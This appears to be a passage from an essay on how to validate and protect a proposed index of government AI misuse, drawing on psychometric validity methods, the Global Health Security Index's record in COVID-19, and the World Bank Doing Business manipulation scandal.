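Psychologists had the same problem with tests of personality and intelligence. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) required that different ways of measuring the same thing agree (convergent validity) and that a measure not agree too closely with measures of something else (discriminant validity).

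A classic failure is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a test of mental alertness. The social intelligence test apparently measured little that was new.

Using one method to measure different things can also create false agreement between them. In another of their examples, schoolchildren rated their classmates, and the ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Perhaps the children gave high marks for everything to classmates they liked.

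To detect both problems, Campbell and Fiske measure at least two constructs by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table. For a misuse index, the constructs are misuse and adoption. One method is to search public records and count documented misuses and documented deployments per million residents. The other is to survey residents, asking whether anyone has used AI to harm them and whether they use AI themselves. This invented matrix passes:

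| | Misuse, records | Misuse, survey | Adoption, records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, survey | 0.65 | | |
| Adoption, records | 0.40 | 0.25 | |
| Adoption, survey | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Countries with many documented misuses also tend to have many victims in the survey (a correlation of 0.65), so the two methods give broadly similar results for misuse. They do for adoption too (0.75). Documented misuses are less strongly correlated with adoption, at 0.30 when adoption is measured by the survey and 0.40 when it is measured from the records. The 0.40 is the stricter test, because both counts come from the same newspapers and files, and a country with many reporters will tend to have more of each. It is still well below 0.65.

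The next matrix fails:

| | Misuse, records | Misuse, survey | Adoption, records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, survey | 0.30 | | |
| Adoption, records | 0.80 | 0.45 | |
| Adoption, survey | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Documented misuses now have a correlation of 0.80 with documented deployments and only 0.30 with victims. Using the same newspapers for both counts can't explain all of the 0.80, because misuses still have a correlation of 0.70 with the adoption survey, which uses no newspapers. The case count is mostly another measure of adoption. With 100 countries, the 0.30 would still be statistically significant, and a publisher who reported only that correlation could present it as confirmation that the count measures misuse.

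Campbell and Fiske also check that the constructs are related in the same way under every method. This requires at least three constructs, so a misuse index could add safeguards to misuse and adoption. Few of the measures they reviewed did well. Campbell compared officers' ratings of their own leadership with their subordinates' ratings. Only one of 11 traits met even the requirement that the two ratings of the same trait agree better than ratings of different traits.

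A misuse index can appear distinct from adoption simply because it is noisy, since random error lowers its correlation with any other measure. Rönkkö and Cho (2022) therefore define discriminant validity using the correlation that remains after allowing for measurement error (*An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*). Suppose a misuse score has a reliability of 0.6 and an adoption measure 0.7, where 1 would mean no random error. If their observed correlation is 0.62, the corrected correlation is about 0.96.

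correlation without random error = 0.62 ÷ √(0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 0.96

The 0.62 looks reassuring, but the two measures are almost the same apart from the noise.

### Why zero correlation is the wrong target

A country without AI can't misuse it, so an accurate count of misuse will usually rise with adoption, and a good misuse score can correlate with adoption too. In the table, two countries have little AI and two have a lot, and the misuse rate is unrelated to how much they have.

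| Country | Deployments per million residents | Misuse rate | Misuses per million residents | Difference from the average at that level of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2% | 2 | −4 |
| B | 100 | 10% | 10 | +4 |
| C | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | −40 |
| D | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | +40 |

A team that required a score to have zero correlation with deployments would have to reject the misuses per million residents, which are exactly right but have a correlation of 0.69.

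The team could force the correlation to zero by publishing the last column instead. C would then score best of the four, far ahead of A, even though the two have the same misuse rate and C has ten times as many misuses per resident. The team should use adoption to test the score but not to calculate it.

The misuse rate is not correlated with adoption in this example, but it could be in reality. For instance, governments that want to persecute critics may buy more surveillance technology than others, and an accurate index should show that correlation.

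### Holding adoption fixed

A better test is whether the score still predicts independent evidence of misuse among countries with similar adoption, income and press freedom. The evidence has to come from sources that the index doesn't use, such as victim surveys or audits of police search logs. If a higher score means more misuse, the team can estimate:

independent evidence = a + b × score + c × adoption + d × income + e × press freedom + error

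The score passes if b is clearly above zero. If b is near zero, the score adds no information about misuse beyond the other three facts about the country.

The two matrices show how much this can matter. Holding only documented deployments fixed, the correlation between documented misuses and surveyed victims becomes:

first matrix: (0.65 − 0.40 × 0.25) ÷ √((1 − 0.40²)(1 − 0.25²)) ≈ 0.62

second matrix: (0.30 − 0.80 × 0.45) ÷ √((1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.45²)) ≈ −0.11

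The first case count keeps nearly all of its predictive power. The second loses all of it, so its original 0.30 came from adoption.

A bad index can pass this test if the team measures adoption badly. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that measurement error in a control variable often leads to false claims that another measure adds something new. In some of its simulations, the false positive rate approaches 100 per cent. If the score, the victim survey and the adoption measure all follow only true adoption, with independent random errors, and each pair has a correlation of 0.7, the score and the survey will still have a partial correlation of about 0.41 after controlling for the adoption measure.

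correlation of score and survey, holding measured adoption fixed = (0.7 − 0.7 × 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.41

The score seems to predict misuse beyond what adoption predicts, although it is only a second noisy measure of adoption. Adding more countries would make this false result look more certain. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend models that estimate the measurement error, but the team would need several measures of adoption to use them.

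Press freedom is harder to adjust for. Holding it fixed removes differences in reporting, but governments that censor the press may also misuse AI more, in which case the adjustment also removes some real differences in misuse. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that the correlations can be identical whether a third variable distorts a relationship or forms part of it. The team should therefore publish the result with and without the adjustment for press freedom.

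The test also needs many countries. The 2023 survey of sexual deepfakes covered ten, which would provide very little data for estimating the five numbers in the equation above.

### The Global Health Security Index in the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic was an unplanned but severe outside test of one country index, the Global Health Security (GHS) Index. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, produced the index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Released on 24 October 2019, about two months before China reported the first COVID-19 cases, it rated 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The average score was 40.2 out of 100, and NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) reported that no country was fully prepared. The United States ranked first with 83.5,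 the United Kingdom second with 77.9, and New Zealand joint 35th with 54.0.

*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 OECD members on their coronavirus cases, deaths, recoveries and testing up to 15 May 2020. New Zealand, with 4 reported deaths per million people, came first. The United States came 32nd, and the United Kingdom, with 495 deaths per million, came 35th. Countries that the index ranked higher for preparedness tended to perform worse, with a rank correlation of −0.41. The data were rough. For example, New Zealand's figures implied 124 recoveries for every 100 cases.

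Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, also found that countries scored as better prepared had more reported deaths per million, with a correlation of 0.31. But when they included age in their model, the score no longer predicted deaths. Each extra percentage point in the share of people aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10 per cent higher.

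Whether the index looked misleading, useless or fairly good also depended on when it was tested. In the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom, Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation between index scores and death rates of 0.52 early on, none by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021.

Many of the early results probably reflected detection bias. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, compared official counts with estimates of all COVID-19 deaths. Official counts included about 75 per cent of the deaths in high-income countries but only 9 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. Two countries that each had 1,000 deaths per million would therefore have reported about 750 and 90. Adjusting for income, they estimated how death rates 300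 days into each country's epidemic varied with its score:

| Death rate | Change with a 10% higher GHS score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | +9% | −2% to +22% |
| Estimated total deaths | −1% | −11% to +10% |
| Estimated total deaths, adjusted for age | −10% | −19% to 0% |

Correcting for undercounting and age reverses the direction of the relationship. The 300-day figures are weak evidence for the index because the first two intervals include zero and the third just reaches it. At 100 days, the age-adjusted death rate was 16 per cent lower, and the interval excluded zero.

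The main defence of the index is *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, by Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), which covers 183 countries. It uses excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, which don't depend on doctors diagnosing COVID-19. To adjust for age, it calculates:

mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group had the American COVID-19 death rate

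A country with 3,000 excess deaths, where its age structure would imply 2,000, has a ratio of 1.5. The correlation between preparedness and excess mortality was 0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it, so better-prepared countries tended to have lower excess mortality once age was taken into account.

This improves on the early studies, but the result depends on which estimates of excess deaths are right. The −0.39 is based on estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. With estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared after adjusting for income. The researchers object that those two sources rely more heavily on reported deaths. The objection is fair, but some of the researchers worked for NTI, which had an interest in the result.

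The index may also have predicted deaths for reasons other than preparedness. Of its six categories, "risk environment" had the strongest correlation, at −0.59. It covers political stability, infrastructure, government effectiveness and similar factors. Emergency response operations, which seem much closer to preparedness, had a correlation of −0.03. "Risk environment" was also the only category that still predicted lower mortality with the other two sets of estimates. A general rating of how well a country is run might have predicted deaths as well as the whole index did.

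Two other studies support that suspicion. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) also corrected for under-reporting and age, among other things, in 177 countries. It found no meaningful association between preparedness indices and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust in government and in other people was more clearly associated with lower infection rates. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covered 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, the relationship weakened and in most years was not statistically significant. Smaller groups make a real effect harder to detect, but this is also the result one would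 expect if the index mostly separated richer countries from poorer ones.

In its own explanation, NTI distinguishes capacity from use. *Risky Business* says that the American detection score reflected strong laboratories and surveillance, but not how individual states carried out testing. The GHS Index team says that it revised the framework for 2021 and that the American and British scores fell. The United States still came first, as Devex reported in *World ‘dangerously unprepared’ for future pandemics, 2021 GHS Index finds* (2021).

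A misuse index that scored capacity would not separate misuse from adoption, since governments can use the same cameras to find kidnappers or to persecute critics. The team building the index needs to choose its outcome evidence before it sees the scores. An index that merely follows press coverage would pass a test against reported cases.

### Tests that need only a few countries

Researchers still disagree about the GHS Index, even though they can count deaths and compare more than 170 countries. A team measuring AI misuse will have less data, so it should also test its score on a few countries where it knows unusually well what happened.

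One test compares countries with high adoption and strong safeguards against countries with low adoption and known abuse. Suppose auditors find that country H has 1,000 police AI systems per million residents and 5 misuses a year, while country L has 50 systems per million and 25 misuses. L should have the worse misuse score, whether the index measures total misuse or the rate of misuse.

A single pair proves little, since a random score would put L and H in the right order half the time. With ten unrelated pairs, a random score would get every order right only about once in a thousand attempts, and a score that followed adoption would get all ten wrong. Someone outside the team should choose the pairs from audits or court findings and keep those findings out of the index until after the test. Otherwise the team would only be checking that it had entered the known abuses correctly.

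A second test checks how the scores respond when purchases jump but conduct doesn't change. The team can start by doubling one country's deployments in a copy of the data and recalculating. The adoption score should rise, and total misuse should stay the same. The misuse rate per deployment will halve, as it did with the harmless translation software.

The paper version of the test misses an indirect effect of buying cameras, which is that they attract reporters. Suppose a police force makes 10 improper searches a year and the press finds 3 of them. The force then buys 500 more cameras, and journalists start asking questions. The next year the force again makes 10 improper searches, but the press finds 6, so the case count doubles. To detect this effect, the team needs to study a real purchase in a place where auditors can confirm that the number of improper searches didn't change.

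The last test uses a leak that reveals past abuse. Suppose leaked files in 2026 show that a police force made 40 improper face searches a year from 2021 to 2023 and then stopped. The index had found 4 of the 40 in each of those years.

| Year | Misuses recorded before the leak | Correct revision | Dating new cases by the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| 2022 | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| 2023 | 4 | 40 | 4 |
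| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 | 0 | 0 | 108 |

To pass, an index must raise its scores for 2021 to 2023. An index that dates cases by their discovery shows a sudden jump in misuse in 2026, more than two years after the searches ended, and may give a new government a worse score for what the old one did. The team therefore has to record both when each misuse happened and when it was discovered. It should also keep earlier editions online so that readers can see what changed and why.

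The leak also shows that the index had detected only a tenth of the searches, a rate the team can rarely measure. If the files end in 2023, the team should replace the zeros for later years with wide ranges.

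## Manipulation and gaming once countries are ranked

A score can pass all of these tests and still mislead once governments know what it counts. That happened to Doing Business, the World Bank index that ranked countries by how cheap and simple they made it to run a firm. Bank staff altered the data of four countries. Many governments also aimed their reforms at exactly what the index scored, which broke no rules but sometimes changed little for firms.

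### How Doing Business ended

China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition of the World Bank's *Doing Business* report and 85th in the final draft of the 2018 edition. The Bank was then asking its member governments for more capital, and Chinese officials had complained for months that the ranking ignored their reforms. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (2021) describes what happened next. Machen, Jones and colleagues at the law firm WilmerHale wrote it for the Bank's board after reviewing 80,000 documents and interviewing more than three dozen current and former employees.

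Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had the team calculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data added, and the result was 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. Another idea was to score China on the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of their average, but applying the same rule to other countries would have raised China's competitors too. Simeon Djankov, an adviser to Georgieva who had helped found the index, then worked with the team's leaders to find numbers they could change for China alone. They looked for points on which there was some "reasonable question", such as a lending law whose effect experts disagreed about. The changes came three days after one of the leaders had approved the final report for printing.

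| Edition | Country | What staff changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | Three data points, on starting a business, credit and taxes | Nearly one point more; 78th instead of 85th |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | A point added for the treatment of debts; less time to comply with a new tax | Meant to put it ahead of Jordan among the "top improvers" |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | Tax data, because its system resembled Saudi Arabia's | No change in rank |
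| 2020 | Azerbaijan | Three reforms not counted | Nearly two points less; off the list of top improvers |

Djankov ordered the changes for Azerbaijan because he suspected its government of influencing the local experts who supplied the data. The team checked the reforms and confirmed most of them, but he overruled the team. He still says he was right, and he could cite an unwritten rule about holding back suspect reforms. He also made a late change to the scoring method, and the staff who objected couldn't point to a written rule against it.

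Employees were afraid, so they made changes they knew were improper. They believed the orders about China came from the top of the Bank. Before the 2020 edition, Djankov had told a team meeting that he had contacts in the ethics office and would find out who complained. Some employees were on short contracts and might have had to leave the United States if the Bank didn't renew them.

Kim told the investigators that his staff may have mistaken his wish to know China's rank for an order to improve it, and the investigators found no proof that he directly ordered any change. Djankov denied any role in revising the 2018 report and said he couldn't remember an email in which he called the changes "excellent work". Georgieva denied asking Djankov to get involved and, in a statement quoted by KRDO, disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her. She had since become head of the International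 Monetary Fund, whose board reviewed the matter and expressed "full confidence" in her. According to *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* (Kurtenbach, 2021), the board found that its review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she played an improper role, which is weaker than finding that she played none.

Staff reported the irregularities in June 2020, after Djankov had left. The World Bank paused the index that August. It announced the index's closure on 16 September 2021 (World Bank, 2021).

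Its successor, Business Ready, gives each economy separate scores for its regulations, its public services and how efficiently firms can deal with both. The World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025) covers 101 economies. It draws on almost 5,000 local experts and a survey of 58,000 firms, so it measures practice as well as law. The Bank also publishes detailed data and the tools to recalculate the scores.

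### Reforms made for the ranking

Altering data makes a score wrong, but a government that shortens its registration forms because an index counts forms gets a correct score under the index's rules, and firms may well benefit. An Indonesian minister openly said one of his regulations was "made to respond to a survey by the World Bank". Rwanda cited a Doing Business indicator in its national strategy for reducing poverty, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*.

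Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, tested whether the ranking itself changed what governments did. The Bank had published data since 2002 but ranked every country only from 2006, so they compared four measures of how hard it was to start a business in 134 countries before and after that year. Allowing for the existing trend, they found that the cost immediately fell by about 5 per cent and the number of procedures by about 2 per cent. Both results were significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the number of days and the capital required did not clearly change. The effect is modest, though the Bank had published lists of the best and worst countries in 2005, which would make any change in 2006 harder to detect.

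About 50 countries had committees that used the index's data to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places, while the others made 1.2 and fell 13. Each reform was associated with a rise of about 1.03 places in countries with committees and 0.55 in the rest. Governments that set up committees may have been keener on reform anyway, but the larger gain per reform suggests that they chose reforms that would raise their rank.

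In an experiment to isolate the effect of a rank, Doshi and colleagues gave 150 American investment professionals the same four economic facts about an unnamed country. They told one group that it ranked 30th in Doing Business, told another that it ranked 130th, and gave a third no rank. On a seven-point scale, the first group was 1.13 points more willing to recommend investing than the second. Compared with no rank, the bad rank lowered willingness by 0.98 points, while the good one raised it by only 0.15, which could easily be chance. Real investors know much more about a country. But if a misuse index affects reputations in a similar way, it would give governments a stronger reason to avoid a terrible rank than to earn an excellent one, and they could avoid a terrible rank by hiding their worst cases.

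When a country rose in the ranking, its firms didn't necessarily benefit. Doshi and colleagues describe a study that compared the index, which mostly scored formal rules, with what firms reported. It found that the rankings were largely unrelated to practice, and that firms in some low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in higher-ranked ones.

### What a misuse ranking would reward

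Suppose a government misuses AI 40 times a year and the press finds half of the cases. The government can cut its documented cases from 20 to 10 by halving its misuse or by halving the share that the press finds. The second may be faster, because prosecuting one newspaper may frighten the others within weeks, while retraining a police force may take years.

The Global Index on Responsible AI, which takes points off for documented government misuse, already contains this incentive. The Netherlands has a raw score of about 77, and its documented cases reduce that by 10 per cent. Suppose it closed its public register of algorithms, lost full marks for disclosure, and no misuse then came to light. In the framework that Adeleke and colleagues set out, disclosure is one of three policy topics in one of five dimensions. If the three count equally:

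weight of disclosure = 1/5 × 0.6 × 1/3 = 4%

score with the register = 77 × 0.90 = 69.3

score without the register = 77 − 4 = 73.0

The Netherlands would raise its score by almost four points if it hid its misuse of AI. Dutch journalists would probably find some cases anyway, but a government with a less independent press could expect to keep most of the gain.

Governments can game a score based on policies in a different way, by passing laws and not enforcing them. A committee like those for Doing Business would look through the scored topics for the easiest points. Parliament can pass a law in an afternoon that requires a warrant for every face search, but enforcing it takes judges and inspectors, whom the government has to pay every year. This is another reason for a misuse index to measure practice, as Business Ready does. It could, for example, survey defence lawyers and people whom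 the police have stopped.

Coders would also be in more danger than the Doing Business employees, who feared for their jobs and visas even though they worked in Washington on data about company registration and taxes. A coder who lives in Belarus and documents secret police searches could go to prison. Local experts run the same risk, and some may soften their answers before anyone threatens them.

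### Defences and their costs

The publisher of a misuse index should not take money from the governments and AI companies it scores, or sell them anything. The World Bank sold advice to some of the governments it ranked. In January 2019 Djankov gave a speech in Saudi Arabia predicting that this advice would bring large gains in Doing Business, and that September the team changed the Saudi data in the country's favor. The World Bank's *Subnational Business Ready (B-READY) Manual and Guide* (2025) still lets client governments pay for city-level versions of the new index.

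Strict funding rules mean a smaller budget and probably fewer countries, as Freedom House's cuts showed. They might not have prevented the World Bank's changes for China, whose influence came from its part-ownership of the Bank. An organisation that governments don't own would be safer, but it would lack the World Bank's authority and access to officials.

**Governments should not control whether their countries are included.** Under the World Bank's *Economies covered by B-READY*, an economy qualifies if it has at least 100,000 people and the team can feasibly collect data there. The population rule is hard to manipulate, but in a misuse index the feasibility rule would let a government get its country left out by expelling researchers. A misuse index should therefore list every country above the population minimum, even those it cannot score. Its team would have to pay for research from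 abroad, often with exiles, and some countries would still have no score.

Newspapers delete articles, sometimes because a government tells them to, so the team compiling an index needs its own copies and must be able to show that nobody has altered them. For Business Ready, the World Bank uses hashes, short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone edits even one character. *B-READY 2025*, a check on whether outsiders can reproduce the results, lists hashes even for files that the Bank doesn't release. If the Doing Business team had given an outsider a hash of the data when it approved the 2018 report, anyone comparing the published data with that hash would have known that something had changed.

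Hashes can't show that the original data were true. They take almost no work to produce, but removing the names of victims and witnesses from thousands of documents would take a lot of staff time, and some files would have to stay closed.

A misuse index should publish a log of changes to its data. The World Bank (2024) included an issue log with the files for the first edition of Business Ready. Each entry in the misuse index's log should give the old and new values, the date, the reason, who approved the change and its effect on the score. Reasons alone wouldn't have exposed the changes for China, since the team had picked changes it could justify. They were suspicious because all three helped the same country and managers already knew its rank. The team behind a misuse index should therefore settle its data before anyone calculates a ranking, and Machen and colleagues suggest that nobody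 outside the team should see the ranks until the report is final.

Changes of method need the same treatment. According to the Oakland Institute's *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, Chile's rank fell under a socialist president, rose under her conservative successor and fell again when she returned. Chile's laws hardly changed in that time, but the Bank kept adjusting its method. An index team should announce such changes an edition ahead and recalculate the old scores. This delays improvements to the index, and a complete log gives unhappy governments a list of the team's mistakes.

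A right of reply lets a government point to evidence it may have that the coder never saw, such as a court order or a search record. In the World Bank's Business Ready, experts nominated by governments answer the same questionnaires as private experts, and the team uses their answers as a check. Only the private experts can change their own answers. The World Bank also holds meetings where governments can ask about the data but not change them, and it publishes the schedule.

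The team behind a misuse index could send each government the evidence, but not the score, and give it 30 days to respond. The team would publish any reply, but would change the coding only if the government supplied new evidence. Large foreign ministries would contest everything, which would take up staff time, while poorer governments might not reply. A more serious problem is that a government would have a month to find any witness who had provided evidence. Where that is a real danger, the team should publish first and invite a reply afterwards.

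To protect coders, the team can publish the evidence and reasoning for each case without the coder's name, and have a small outside panel check coders for competence and conflicts of interest. Readers then have to trust the panel, and governments will say the anonymous coders are foreign agents. Coders may still be identifiable in a country with only three experts on police software, especially if the team publishes a detailed log of searches and interviews. In such places, the team may have to rely on researchers abroad and miss some cases.

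Coders need protection from their own managers too. Longer contracts and a complaints office outside the organisation would have helped the Doing Business staff, but both cost money.

A gain of less than one point moved China up seven places. If countries were grouped into ten-point bands instead of given exact ranks, and scores were spread evenly, a gain of 0.9 points would move a country up a band only 9 per cent of the time. But a country just below a boundary would have more to gain from a small manipulation than it has now, so the team should check late changes near boundaries especially carefully.

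Bands would also attract less attention than ranks, which the Bank introduced for that purpose. Its staff wrote in 2005 that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". The director responsible for Business Ready credits the old rankings with helping to spur nearly 4,000 reforms, according to Inquirer Business' *World Bank set to launch more robust, transparent business climate rankings*. Ranks may come back anyway. The head of a Philippine government agency announced in January 2026 that the country had placed 53rd of 101 in Business Ready, according to The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026), although the Bank scores its pillars and topics separately. To prevent such league tables, a team would have to withhold the exact scores, and outsiders could then no longer check its arithmetic.
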